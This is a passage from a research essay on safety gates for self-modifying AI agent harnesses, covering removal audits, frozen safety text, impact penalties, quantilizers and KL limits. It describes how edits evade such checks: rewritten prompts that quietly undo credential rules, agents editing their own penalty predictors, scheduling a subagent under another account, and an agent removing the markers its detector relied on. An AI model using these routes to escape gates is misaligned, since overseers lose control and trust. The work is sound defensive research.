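Margin is also a coarse measure. A harness with only owner labels and one with only credential matching both have a margin of 1 under DeepSeek, but under Qwen3-30B the first did harm in 22.5 per cent of runs and the second in 57.5 per cent. Qwen3-30B, the weaker model, depended mainly on the labels. It misused credentials in 2 of 200 runs with the labels and at least one other safeguard, and in 89 of 200 without the labels.

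This part of the evidence should be read with caution, because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5 per cent of ordinary AppWorld tasks and few companies would choose it for this work. When So and colleagues switched to the stronger models Luna and Sol, the gates' results differed by only about 2.5 percentage points among harnesses still protected under DeepSeek. They also assume that an operator moves the harness to another model without a new audit, and they have no estimate of how often that happens.

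The loss of a safeguard can stay hidden when a strong model behaves safely without it. In a simulated shop, So and colleagues deleted the rule that an agent must ask for confirmation before changing a customer's data, but DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The deletion would matter only with a model that doesn't ask unless told to.

### Edits that keep the rules and change the behaviour

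Real proposers rarely delete a whole rule. In 18 loops, So and colleagues let a language model rewrite the harness freely, usually to make it cheaper to run. Under one proposed rewrite, the agent had to check the account after login only if it was unclear who owned the credentials, whereas the original rule required the check every time. When each version was the only safeguard, harm got through in 63 per cent of runs with the rewritten check and 38 per cent with the original.

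They also ran GEPA, an existing program that improves prompts, three times with a score based only on task success. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had rewritten the template for login notes to tell the agent to log in with the stored credentials. Under DeepSeek, the rules overrode this instruction and none of the three harnesses did harm. Under Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses with the rewritten template misused credentials in 2 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with none of 80 for the original.

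The numbers are small, and the harm came from only two or three tasks per harness, so this is a case study. But it shows a gap in the definition of margin, which counts only the safeguards that people have listed. GEPA left all of those safeguards in place but added an instruction that worked against them.

A language model acting as a judge did not reliably detect weakened safeguards. It flagged 17 of GEPA's 45 rewrites of the credential rules as weaker, but So and colleagues read them and found that only 2 were. Thirteen of the others had replaced the original check with a stricter one. The judge also marked every safeguard in the two harmful harnesses as intact.

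### Freezing the safety text

The simplest remedy is to restore the parent's safety text before testing each child. This is one of several ways to limit what a change may write. In four of the free-rewriting loops, it kept every safeguard and still allowed improvement. The final harnesses solved 72.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, compared with 40 per cent for the original and 60 per cent for the greedy loops. The final harnesses did no harm under DeepSeek and did harm in 1.9 per cent of trap runs under Qwen3-30B.

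Freezing also worked under selection. In three-step OpsSim, So and colleagues froze only the rule to ask the owner. All six loops stayed protected while the gate deleted other safeguards that lowered the score, and success was about 5 points lower than in the greedy loops. But this method requires knowing which rule to freeze, which So and colleagues already knew from the combinations they had measured. The right rule may differ between models.

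Text outside the frozen section can also override it. In one loop, the proposer added a tip there that discouraged extra account checks. Restoring the safety text wouldn't have stopped GEPA's new template either, unless the template counted as safety text. One fix, suggested by So and colleagues, is to lock every instruction about credentials, accounts or identity. This is safer than locking one section but leaves the proposer less to improve.

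### Removing each safeguard in turn

A removal audit removes one safeguard from the child, tests the child, and restores the safeguard before removing the next. If the child is protected before any removal and after each one, its margin is at least 2. The procedure resembles mutation testing, in which programmers insert faults into software to see whether their tests detect them.

With $k$ safeguards, testing the removal of each one alone takes $k$ tests, testing every pair takes $k(k-1)/2$, and testing every combination takes $2^k$. For ten safeguards, that is 10, 45 and 1,024 tests. For each removal, So and colleagues ran 30 trap tasks, and they skipped the audit for edits that did not change the safety text.

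In AppWorld this gate kept all six loops protected without lowering success, although its average final margin was 1.33 and not the intended 2. Thirty runs are too few for a limit of 5 per cent. The gate allowed one harmful run in 30, so a system whose true harm rate is 10 per cent passes with probability

$$0.9^{30} + 30 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^{29} \approx 0.18.$$

The gate wrongly accepted 4 of 22 deletions for this kind of reason. More runs would reduce the errors in proportion to how many the operator can do.

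The removal audit lowers success more when safeguards slow the agent down. In three-step OpsSim, it again kept every loop protected, but it did so by keeping three safeguards, and success fell to about 65 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the greedy gate. Whether the protection justifies the lower success rate depends on how bad the harm is, which the audit doesn't measure.

Removing one safeguard at a time also doesn't test for a failure that disables several together. A change of model can cause such a failure, and so can a crash in a program that two safeguards depend on. An auditor can remove safeguards that share a dependency as a group. The auditor can also run the audit under a weaker model, but in AppWorld the gate then accepted no deletions, so it had much the same effect as freezing the text and used more resources.

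### Checking what a safeguard does

The removal audit can pass a safeguard that is still present but no longer does much. In all three free-rewriting loops with this gate, the proposer weakened credential matching. According to So and colleagues, *Gate Presence Is Not a Safety Invariant* (Kumar, Talreja and Jha, 2026) addresses this problem with a semantic floor, which requires an edited safety check to behave like a reference version.

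A semantic floor would reject an edit that keeps the name of a permission check but makes it approve everything. It can still accept a masked deletion if it tests only the behaviour of the whole system under the current model. When So and colleagues projected a simple version that requires only that the child stay protected, the system never became unprotected, but its margin settled at 1. Testing each safeguard with the others switched off would be stricter, and would have revealed the difference between 63 and 38 per cent for the rewritten account check.

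The same difficulty occurs in ordinary programming. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, asked language models to revise small programs ten times, for example to add features or improve speed. In one case, a model asked to simplify the code deleted a function that validated user input. Two security scanners reported no new fault because the program still had a second protection, a way of building database queries that blocks a common attack.

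One remedy uses "semantic anchors", records of security-critical code that each revision must preserve. The system finds such code partly by name and partly by tracing how user input reaches dangerous operations, such as opening a file. It rejects a revision that breaks an important anchor, fails a test, adds a fault that a scanner can detect, or changes too many lines.

A separate language model counted security weaknesses before and after the ten revisions. They had increased in about 12 of 96 series without protection (12.5 per cent), 20 of 96 with a scanner as the gate (20.8 per cent), and 2 of 96 with the full system (2.1 per cent). Chen and colleagues suggest that passing the scan made the revising model more likely to attempt larger rewrites. However, the difference between 12 and 20 could easily be chance, and a gate that combined the scanner with ordinary tests had the same 12.5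 per cent rate as no protection. The drop to 2 is more convincing, although the programs came from only 24 samples and the count depends on the reviewing model's judgement.

The protection also reduced the completion rate for requested revisions, from 100 per cent in the unprotected system to 77 per cent in the full system. Some anchors record only a function's name, inputs and type of result, so an edit that empties the function could leave the anchor intact. Semantic floors address this problem.

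### Checking that the test can fail

A removal audit is informative only if its tasks and detector can reveal harm. An auditor can check this by removing every safeguard at once. In AppWorld this raised the harm rate to 69 per cent, so a low rate after removing just one safeguard suggests that the others still prevent harm. If no harm appears with every safeguard removed, the detector may be broken, the traps may be too easy to avoid, or the model may avoid the harm on its own, as DeepSeek did in the simulated shop. The audit can't measure margin in any of these cases.

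*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a similar test for a gate that relies on a model's judgement. The tester takes a real input to the gate, makes a copy with all information about the property being judged removed, and scores both versions the same number of times. If the scores match, the property does not influence the gate's decision. The test took 40 calls to the model, and the paper recommends repeating it whenever the model, the prompt or the request format changes.

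Ordinary software tests can have this weakness too. *Hard-Gate Candidacy in a Deployed Validator Suite* (2026) mentions research on pseudo-tested code, which a test suite runs but programmers can delete without any test failing. A safeguard in such code would look well tested until somebody tried removing it.

A check that works today may also stop working as the system around it changes. For instance, a detector may search for a log entry that later versions no longer write. *Bounded Loops* (2026) calls such a check hollow and proposes a warning sign, a fall in the share of faulty work the check rejects even though its own code hasn't changed. Measuring that share requires knowing which work is faulty, so an operator can plant the same set of faults each time, which can include missing safeguards.

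The tests then have to continue as long as the system keeps changing. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) applies one set of safety requirements to six further releases of an agent system, as the system gained memory, parallel tool use and a way to change itself. For a removal audit, a change of model should count as a new release even if nobody has edited the harness, because the margin measured with the old model may no longer hold.

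## Limiting the effects nobody listed

A removal audit tests only the safeguards that somebody has written down. To limit effects that no one has thought of, developers need a method that doesn't require naming them. They can restrict what a change may write, penalize every change according to how much it alters, or select less strongly for a high score.

### Restricting what a change may write

People who prove programs correct face a version of the frame problem. A sorting routine could meet a specification that requires the list to end up in order and still change the customer database. Nobody can list everything that should stay the same, so programmers write a frame condition, which lists what the routine may change. In the verification language Dafny, this is a "modifies" clause. The verifier rejects any routine that might write to existing data outside the clause, including data that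 nobody thought to protect.

Separation logic, a method for reasoning about memory that John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, has a rule for this:

$$\frac{\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\;C\;\{Q * R\}}$$

The top line means that if condition $P$ holds before program $C$ runs, $Q$ holds when it finishes. The star joins conditions about separate parts of memory. By this "frame rule", a proof about the memory $C$ uses also shows that any condition $R$ about other memory still holds afterwards, provided $C$ doesn't assign to a variable that appears in $R$. The programmer can choose $R$ after finishing the proof.

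An acceptance gate can apply the same idea to an edit. Suppose a company lets the proposer change only the file containing its agent's search tool. The gate computes a checksum (a short code that depends on a file's contents) for every other file before and after the edit, and rejects the edit if any checksum differs. This check doesn't require interpreting the files, but it has to run somewhere the edit can't change. Freezing the safety text, as So and colleagues did, is a narrower restriction of this kind.

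The restriction limits what the edit writes directly, but not what happens when the child runs. The new search tool might delete files that the edit itself never touched. The company can prevent some of this by also restricting the running child, for example with operating-system permissions. Other effects would remain:

- The permission check may be in a protected file that the search tool used to call. If the edit removes the call, the check stays intact but never runs.
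- A human reviewer may read the tool's output and change the permissions because of it.
- The tool may use so much processor time that a safety monitor falls behind. Running time isn't part of the memory that the frame rule describes.

Restricting which of a trained model's weights can be changed shows very little about how its behaviour will change. Even LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights alone, can change a model's answers on subjects outside the training data, because the model uses the added matrices for every answer. The frame rule doesn't apply here because it requires separate parts of memory, and a model's behaviours share weights.

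Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that constraints only move the difficulty from designing a reward to choosing the constraints. This objection is strong when the constraints list forbidden outcomes, but weaker when they list the files an edit may change, because that list can be short and protects everything else by default. With such a list, the company loses improvements that require changing several parts of the system at once.

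### Charging for change in general

An impact penalty permits any change but makes larger ones more expensive. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $r$ is the task reward for action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $d$ measures how far the resulting state is from a baseline state $s'$, and the constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues want an agent not to break a vase just to save a few steps, but to break eggs when its task is to make an omelette. A suitable $\beta$ makes the penalty larger than the small gain from breaking the vase but smaller than the reward for the omelette.

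Their measure of change is relative reachability. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$. It equals $\gamma_r^N$ if the fastest route takes $N$ steps, where $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor of at most 1, and 0 if there is no route. When outcomes are uncertain, it is the best expected value of $\gamma_r^N$. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all $M$ states that the system could be in. With $s$ as the current state and $s'$ as the baseline, it is

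$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{y} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; y) - R(s; y)\big).$$

A small invented example shows how it works. An agent either has its past logs or has lost them, and it runs either old or new code. It can switch the code in either direction in one step. It can also delete the logs in one step, but it can't recover them. With $\gamma_r = 0.9$ and the parent as the baseline, the reachabilities are:

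| State to reach | From the parent (logs, old code) | After a code edit (logs, new code) | After deleting the logs (no logs, old code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs, old code | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Logs, new code | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| No logs, old code | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| No logs, new code | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Penalty | – | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

Deleting the logs has ten times the penalty of the code edit, although nobody told the agent that logs matter. If each edit adds 0.01 to the utility, the gate accepts the code edit and rejects the deletion for any $\beta$ between about 0.021 and 0.21. But somebody had to include the logs in the description of the state. If they had been left out, the agent would have only two states, deleting the logs would look the same as doing nothing, and the penalty would be 0.

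Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures change by the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_i$ in addition to its main reward $R$. For each one, $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total discounted reward the agent could earn by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as well as possible for that goal. The action $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. The agent then maximises

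$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty, as $\beta$ does above.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to fix bugs, explain past actions and translate documents, and the agent could earn 10 points on each if it did nothing. After deleting its logs, it could still earn 10 for fixing bugs, but 0 for explaining past actions and 11 for translating documents, because the deletion frees disk space that helps with translation. The changes add up to 11, so the penalty is $11/30 \approx 0.37$ times $\lambda$.

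Turner and colleagues chose the auxiliary rewards at random, yet as few as five were enough for the agent to avoid the side effect in their tests on small grids. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal is linked to the ability to achieve others. Breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with every goal that needs the equipment, including ones the designers haven't yet specified. This is encouraging, but an agent has far fewer ways to cause harm on a grid with a few objects than on a computer.

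AUP also penalises gains in ability. If an edit raises all three totals from 10 to 12, the penalty is 0.2 times $\lambda$, the same as if it had lowered them to 8. This is awkward for a self-improving system, whose edits are often meant to increase ability. Turner and colleagues count gains because disabling its off-switch makes an agent more able to pursue other goals. In related tests by Krakovna and colleagues, some penalties that counted only losses led the agent to disable the switch.

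### What to compare the change with

The choice of baseline can create bad incentives of its own. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

| Baseline | State used for comparison | Possible failure | Example in a self-modifying system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state when the agent started | Interference, which means preventing changes that others make | The system stops an engineer from adding a permanent safeguard |
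| Inaction | The state that would exist now if the agent had never acted | Offsetting, which means undoing the task after collecting the reward | The system fixes a bug, receives credit and then restores the bug |
| Stepwise inaction | The state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action | The agent has no reason to repair earlier damage | The system disables backups for a test and doesn't restore them |

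In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. With the starting-state baseline, agents penalised by relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, because a state with uneaten sushi becomes unreachable once somebody eats it. In another environment, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt. With the inaction baseline, agents under several versions of the penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

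The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects because it only skips the agent's latest action. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, the baseline also contains a broken vase. Designers can address this by predicting several steps ahead with and without the action.

Turner and colleagues calculate how large the error can be for an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on. Disabling the switch now is worth $1/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and waiting one step first is worth $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1 because the $Q$-value for waiting includes the reward the agent would get by disabling the switch at the next step. If the penalty compared disabling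 the switch with actually shutting down, it would be $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250 at their usual setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. A self-edit may also do its damage many steps later, so a gate that looks one step ahead can underestimate the change just as badly.

Even when a penalty accounts for predicted side effects, an agent may have no incentive to prevent them. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let wind knock over a vase. With the stepwise baseline and prediction, the agent receives the penalty when it opens the door. Closing the door afterwards would save the vase but wouldn't remove the penalty. They conclude that designers still need a baseline that encourages useful repairs without encouraging an agent to undo its task.

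Doing nothing isn't always safe. A car whose driver does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a penalty based on how much worse an action is than inaction would leave a lot of harm unpenalized. For a self-modifying system, keeping the parent version is usually a sensible default, but not if it has a security hole that attackers are already using.

### Limits of an impact penalty

A penalty on the amount of change doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for each kilogram of waste, and so may choose a process that emits a little toxic waste over one that emits a lot of harmless oxygen. A gate that penalises the number of changed lines has the same weakness, because deleting a permission check may change only one line.

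Choosing $\beta$ is also difficult. One method is to start with a $\beta$ so large that the agent does nothing, then reduce it, say by half each time, until the agent becomes useful. This would work in the logs example, because the largest suitable $\beta$ is ten times the smallest. But if the largest were less than twice the smallest, halving could skip every suitable value. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, warn that an agent could go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous, and that in some cases no safe setting exists.

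Exact relative reachability also takes too much computation for most real systems. Twenty items with two possible conditions each give about a million states and a trillion pairs of states. Schimpf and Fluri add in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that current methods learn their estimates by exploring, so they give no guarantee before the agent first acts in the real world. The methods they review also assume that the agent can observe everything relevant. Schimpf and Fluri ran no experiments, but these assumptions are clear from the formulas.

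### A system that computes its own penalty

For a self-modifying system, there is a further problem, which Armstrong and Levinstein recognised early. They give an AI the utility

$$U = u - \mu R,$$

where $u$ represents the task, $R$ the penalty for impact and $\mu$ the weight of the penalty. One version of $R$ uses a huge number of unrelated measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. It compares the probabilities of their values if the AI is on with the probabilities if it never came on. The hope is that a powerful AI couldn't make large changes without disturbing some of them.

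The AI estimates those probabilities itself, so an edit to its prediction module can reduce the penalty without reducing the impact. In the AUP example, a child that wrongly predicts it could never explain its past actions would assign that goal a probability of 0 with or without the logs, so it would calculate no loss from deleting them. Buteau's penalty on self-modification, which uses expected free energy, also depends on the agent's own predictions.

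Armstrong and Levinstein consider the argument that an AI that wants low impact will make sure its successors want it too, but they don't find it fully reassuring. The definition of the impact penalty $R$ might refer to "the output of that box over there", and the AI could alter the box. Even if the formula stays the same, an edit to the code that prepares its inputs can change the result.

For the systems described here, it is better to have a fixed program outside the agent calculate the penalty, using a model that the proposer can't edit. This prevents a child from approving its own changes with a damaged predictor. But the fixed model may predict the system less accurately as children develop new abilities, and updating the model would require the same care as any other change to the gate.

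### Acting through a second agent

Armstrong later described a way around these penalties in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. A robot on a grid can assemble a second robot from parts. An impact penalty applies when the first robot's ability to reach a certain red button changes. With the stepwise baseline, the first robot can avoid the penalty as follows:

1. It programs the second robot to do nothing for two turns and then do whatever the first robot wants done.
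2. It switches the second robot on. The first robot could still walk to the button as quickly as before, so its own ability hasn't changed and the penalty is zero.
3. It then does nothing. The baseline compares doing nothing with doing nothing, so the penalty remains zero whatever the second robot does.

A coding agent could do something similar by scheduling a program to start tomorrow under another account. The agent itself would gain no permissions.

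The inaction baseline still places some restrictions on the second robot. Roughly, a rule against gaining the ability to do something becomes a rule against doing it. Armstrong finds that a second agent allows the first to become more powerful than the penalty was meant to permit, but not weaker. The loophole therefore undermines AUP, which is meant to limit an agent's power, more than relative reachability, which is meant to keep options open.

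Armstrong notes that the trick requires the first robot to give up some control. If it can order the second robot to the button, it becomes better able to get the button pressed, and the penalty applies. The penalty therefore helps when an agent needs to keep giving orders, but a scheduled program may not need any.

Designers could try to count the second agent's abilities as the first agent's. Armstrong objects that they would need to identify a second agent in advance, and that a boulder set rolling in the right direction might work just as well as a second agent. A commenter on his post suggested removing the comparison with inaction, but recognised that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals. Another commenter disputed that impact measures need detailed knowledge of their surroundings, arguing that simple measures already work in complex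 environments.

Software makes part of the problem easier. An operating system keeps a list of running programs and can trace each one to the program that started it. A gate can count every program the child started as part of the child, and refuse it permission to create accounts or scheduled jobs. The gate would still miss cases where the child leaves instructions in a shared document and another company's agent later follows them.

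### Selecting less strongly for the score

A developer can also limit how much the score influences which changes survive. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a paper for a 2016 workshop. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer chooses at random from the highest-scoring few per cent of ordinary actions, rather than always choosing the one with the highest score.

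For a self-modifying system, "ordinary" changes are those from the base distribution $D$, before any selection by score. Rank those changes by score, keep the top fraction $q$, and sample from $D$ within that fraction. The probability $Q(a)$ of choosing a change $a$ can then be at most $D(a)/q$. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of its unlisted effects. The expected cost satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

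Sampling from the top 10 per cent can therefore multiply the expected unlisted harm by at most 10, even if nobody knows what the harm is. The bound requires the harm, $c$, to be non-negative. Suppose half the ordinary changes have an unlisted harm of 1 and the other half have an unlisted benefit of 1, so the average harm is 0. If the score ranks all the harmful changes first, sampling from the top half raises the average harm to 1.

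Taylor also showed that a quantilizer is the best choice for someone who knows only that the base distribution has a limited expected harm. If a selection rule made some change more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, all of the harm might come from that change, and the rule would then break the bound. Among rules that stay within this limit, the one with the highest expected score raises the probability of the best-scoring changes by the full factor of $1/q$, which is what a quantilizer does.

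The same bound holds for an acceptance gate that accepts a fraction $q$ of ordinary proposals. In the earlier example of a gate that accepts every deletion of a slow safety check, 5.95 per cent of all proposals pass and 1 per cent are harmful. The bound is therefore $0.01/0.0595 \approx 17$ per cent, which equals the share of harmful changes found there.

Many developers take a simpler approach, which is to generate $n$ independent proposals and keep the best. Whichever proposal wins, its cost is at most the total cost of all $n$:

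$$c(a_{\text{best}}) \le c(a_1) + \cdots + c(a_n),$$
$$\mathbb{E}[c(a_{\text{best}})] \le n\,\mathbb{E}_D[c].$$

If an ordinary edit has an expected harm of 0.001 from unlisted side effects, the highest-scoring of 50 such edits has an expected harm of at most 0.05. The worst case nearly reaches this bound. If one edit in a thousand does a harm of 1, the rest do none, and the score always prefers the harmful ones, then a harmful edit is chosen whenever at least one appears among the 50. This happens with probability $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049$, which is also the expected harm.

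Choosing from more proposals has diminishing returns. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 50 is on average about 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 500 about 3.04. Going from 50 to 500 proposals raises the maximum risk tenfold but the average best score by only about 0.8 standard deviations.

To use the bound, a developer has to know the base cost. If the cost is 1 for a harmful edit and 0 otherwise, the developer needs about 3,000 independent edits, sampled from the proposer before any selection and all found harmless, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate of harmful edits is below 0.001. A sample of this size could still miss an edit that occurs once in a million proposals and causes a loss of 1,000, although that edit alone would add 0.001 to the expected cost. The proposer's edits may also be unsafe before any selection, for example if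 earlier training has taught it to cheat on tests.

### When the child becomes the next proposer

The bounds cover one selection from a known base distribution. If harms add up over $k$ rounds of choosing the best of $n$ edits from a fixed proposer, the expected total harm is at most $kn$ times the expected harm of one ordinary edit. In the example, ten rounds of choosing the best of 50 would cause an expected harm of at most 0.5. Masked deletions don't fit this calculation, because the harm from losing a second safeguard depends on whether the first is still there.

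In the Darwin Gödel Machine, each agent rewrites its own code, so accepting an edit also changes which edits are likely to be proposed next. An edit that does no direct harm may produce a child agent that proposes harmful edits half the time. Multiplying the original 0.001 by 50 does not account for this change.

The expected harm from a whole series of edits can be bounded. In each round, choosing the best of $n$ candidates makes any given edit at most $n$ times as likely as it would be without selection, given the edits so far. Any given series of $k$ edits is therefore at most $n^k$ times as likely, so the expected harm is at most $n^k$ times what it would be without selection. For two rounds of choosing the best of 50, the factor is 2,500, so if two unselected rounds have an expected harm of 0.002, the bound is 5. If harm is scored as 1 when the series does harm and 0 when it doesn't,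 the expected harm can't exceed 1 anyway, so a bound of 5 is useless.

Keeping the proposer fixed prevents this growth only if its inputs stay fixed too. A language model with unchanged weights will still suggest different edits if its prompt includes the scores of earlier ones. To keep the original base distribution, a developer would have to leave those scores out, which could make the proposals less useful.

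### Scores that correlate with the true value

A developer may have evidence that the score usually agrees with what people want. Laidlaw and colleagues define an $r$-correlated proxy as a score whose correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the situations that arise under a base policy. Their example is a traffic controller scored on the average speed of cars. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds correlate with shorter commutes, but this correlation can break down once the controller optimises for speed.

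A version for single edits shows how their bound works. Let $Z$ be the score and $T$ the true value, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base distribution $D$. Then

$$Z = rT + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,V,$$

where $V$ is an error that has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and doesn't correlate with $T$ among ordinary edits. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of edits after selection. The chi-squared divergence

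$$\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,D) = \sum_a D(a)\left(\frac{\mu(a)}{D(a)} - 1\right)^2$$

measures how far $\mu$ has moved from $D$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, selection can raise the average of $V$ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[T] \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,D)}\Big).$$

The true value must improve if the score rises enough relative to the shift away from ordinary edits, measured by $\chi^2$. Suppose $r = 0.8$ and scores follow a normal distribution. Sampling from the top half raises the average score by 0.80 with a $\chi^2$ of 1, so the true value rises by at least 0.25. Sampling from the top tenth raises the average score by 1.75, but $\chi^2$ is 9 and the lower bound falls to −0.06. If the errors were normally distributed and independent of the true value, sampling from the top tenth would raise the true value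 by about 1.4. The bound is lower because it also covers the much worse case in which the highest scores contain most of the error.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a lower bound by considering every true reward that has the assumed correlation with the score:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[T] \;\ge\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[Z] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu\,\|\,D) - \mathbb{E}_\mu[Z]^2}.$$

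For the top half, this raises the guaranteed improvement from 0.25 to 0.28. Both bounds become positive at the same point, so they guarantee an improvement in the same cases. Liu and colleagues also point out that there is no protection in situations the base policy never reaches, because a correlation measured elsewhere provides no information about them.

For agents that act over time, Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often the new and base policies reach each combination of state and action. A small difference in actions can lead to very different states, as when a driver turns the wheel slightly at the wrong moment. They tested a penalty based on this comparison in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and language-model training, and it gave better results on the true reward than the usual penalty on differences in actions. In tests on five environments, Liu and colleagues'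 method did better than Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty under the worst reward consistent with the assumed correlation.

### Why a small KL divergence can be misleading

Developers who train language models with human feedback often penalise the KL divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in 2024 that this penalty can fail when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but are no more useful than the original model.

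Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose one ordinary edit in a million has an error that adds 1,000 points to its score, and one in a trillion has an error that adds a million points. A policy can choose such edits much more often and otherwise behave as before:

| Error | Base frequency | New frequency | Average gain in score | KL divergence | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
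| 1,000 points | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-2}$ | 10 | 0.082 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 points | $10^{-12}$ | $10^{-4}$ | 100 | 0.0017 | 100 |

The gain in score rises tenfold from the first row to the second, while the KL divergence falls. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the ratio between an edit's new and old probabilities, so it increases slowly when a very rare edit becomes more likely but is still rare. The chi-squared divergence uses the square of that ratio and increases with the gain.

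In the first row, the policy makes the faulty edit 10,000 times as likely. Choosing the best of 50 can produce a KL divergence of 2.93, about 36 times the policy's, but it can't make any edit more than 50 times as likely. A cap on KL divergence is therefore a poor substitute for a cap on the number of proposals if a rare edit could do serious harm.

Kwa and colleagues also found that optimisation with a KL penalty can work well when the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. The reward models they measured seemed to have light-tailed errors. Their result therefore shows a limit on what a KL penalty can guarantee, but it isn't evidence that current training usually fails in this way. A score for self-modification may have heavier tails, since an edit that breaks a timer could make the system appear enormously faster.

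### Choosing among the limits

| | Restrict writes | Charge for change | Select less strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | The items an edit can alter directly | Losses of reachable states, or changes in ability | How much likelier selection makes any harmful edit |
| Main assumption | The gate checks every item and the edit can't alter the gate | The state description, baseline and predictions are good enough | Ordinary proposals have a low, known expected cost |
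| What it can miss | Behaviour of the child and of anyone who reads its output | Small harmful changes, and actions through other agents | Harm that is already common among proposals, and later changes to the proposer |
| What it costs | Improvements that need protected files | Useful large changes, and much computation | Some of the gain in score |
| Strength of the evidence | Proofs about direct writes | Mostly tests on small grids | Proofs about one selection from a fixed distribution |

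A developer can combine write restrictions, an impact penalty and a limit on the number of proposals. Write restrictions can keep the gate that accepts changes, the penalty's prediction model and the proposer fixed, which the other two methods need. The best of five proposals then has at most five times the expected unlisted harm of an ordinary one. For a coding agent, this combination is easier to justify than an impact penalty alone, because the developer can count proposals and check files exactly but can only estimate how much a change will affect the world.

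## Deciding on a long series of changes

A rule that works well for one change can fail over several hundred, because small errors and losses accumulate. Someone designing a rule for a long run first has to decide how each known side effect should affect whether a change is accepted.

### A weight, a limit or an outside check

Suppose a company can measure how often its coding agent damages users' files. It could subtract that harm rate from the score with a weight $\lambda$. An edit that raises success by $g$ and harm by $h$ then changes the score by

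$$\Delta = g - \lambda h.$$

An edit that adds 0.10 to success and 0.02 to harm has $\Delta = 0.10 - 0.02\lambda$, so it passes whenever $\lambda$ is below 5. With $\lambda = 4$, five such edits in a row would all pass and together raise the harm rate by 0.10.

Including a side effect in the score with a weight makes sense when people are willing to trade it for success, as with money or running time, and it rewards edits that reduce the harm. But a large enough gain in success can outweigh any amount of harm, and somebody has to choose how much harm a given gain is worth.

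A hard limit instead rejects any child whose harm rate exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.05. If the system starts out harmless, two of these edits pass and the third fails, because it would bring the rate to 0.06. The limit has to apply to the child's total harm, because a cap of 0.02 on the increase over the parent would let every one of these edits pass. Hard limits suit damage that no gain could justify. But they give no reason to reduce harm that is already below the limit, so a series of edits can raise harm all the way to it. They can also reject a child with large benefits for exceeding the limit slightly.

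Whether a side effect is given a weight or a limit, the proposer can gain by changing the measurement without reducing the harm, as when an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its detector relied on. *The Self-Improvement Problem* argues more generally that a proposer able to anticipate the gate can optimise against it.

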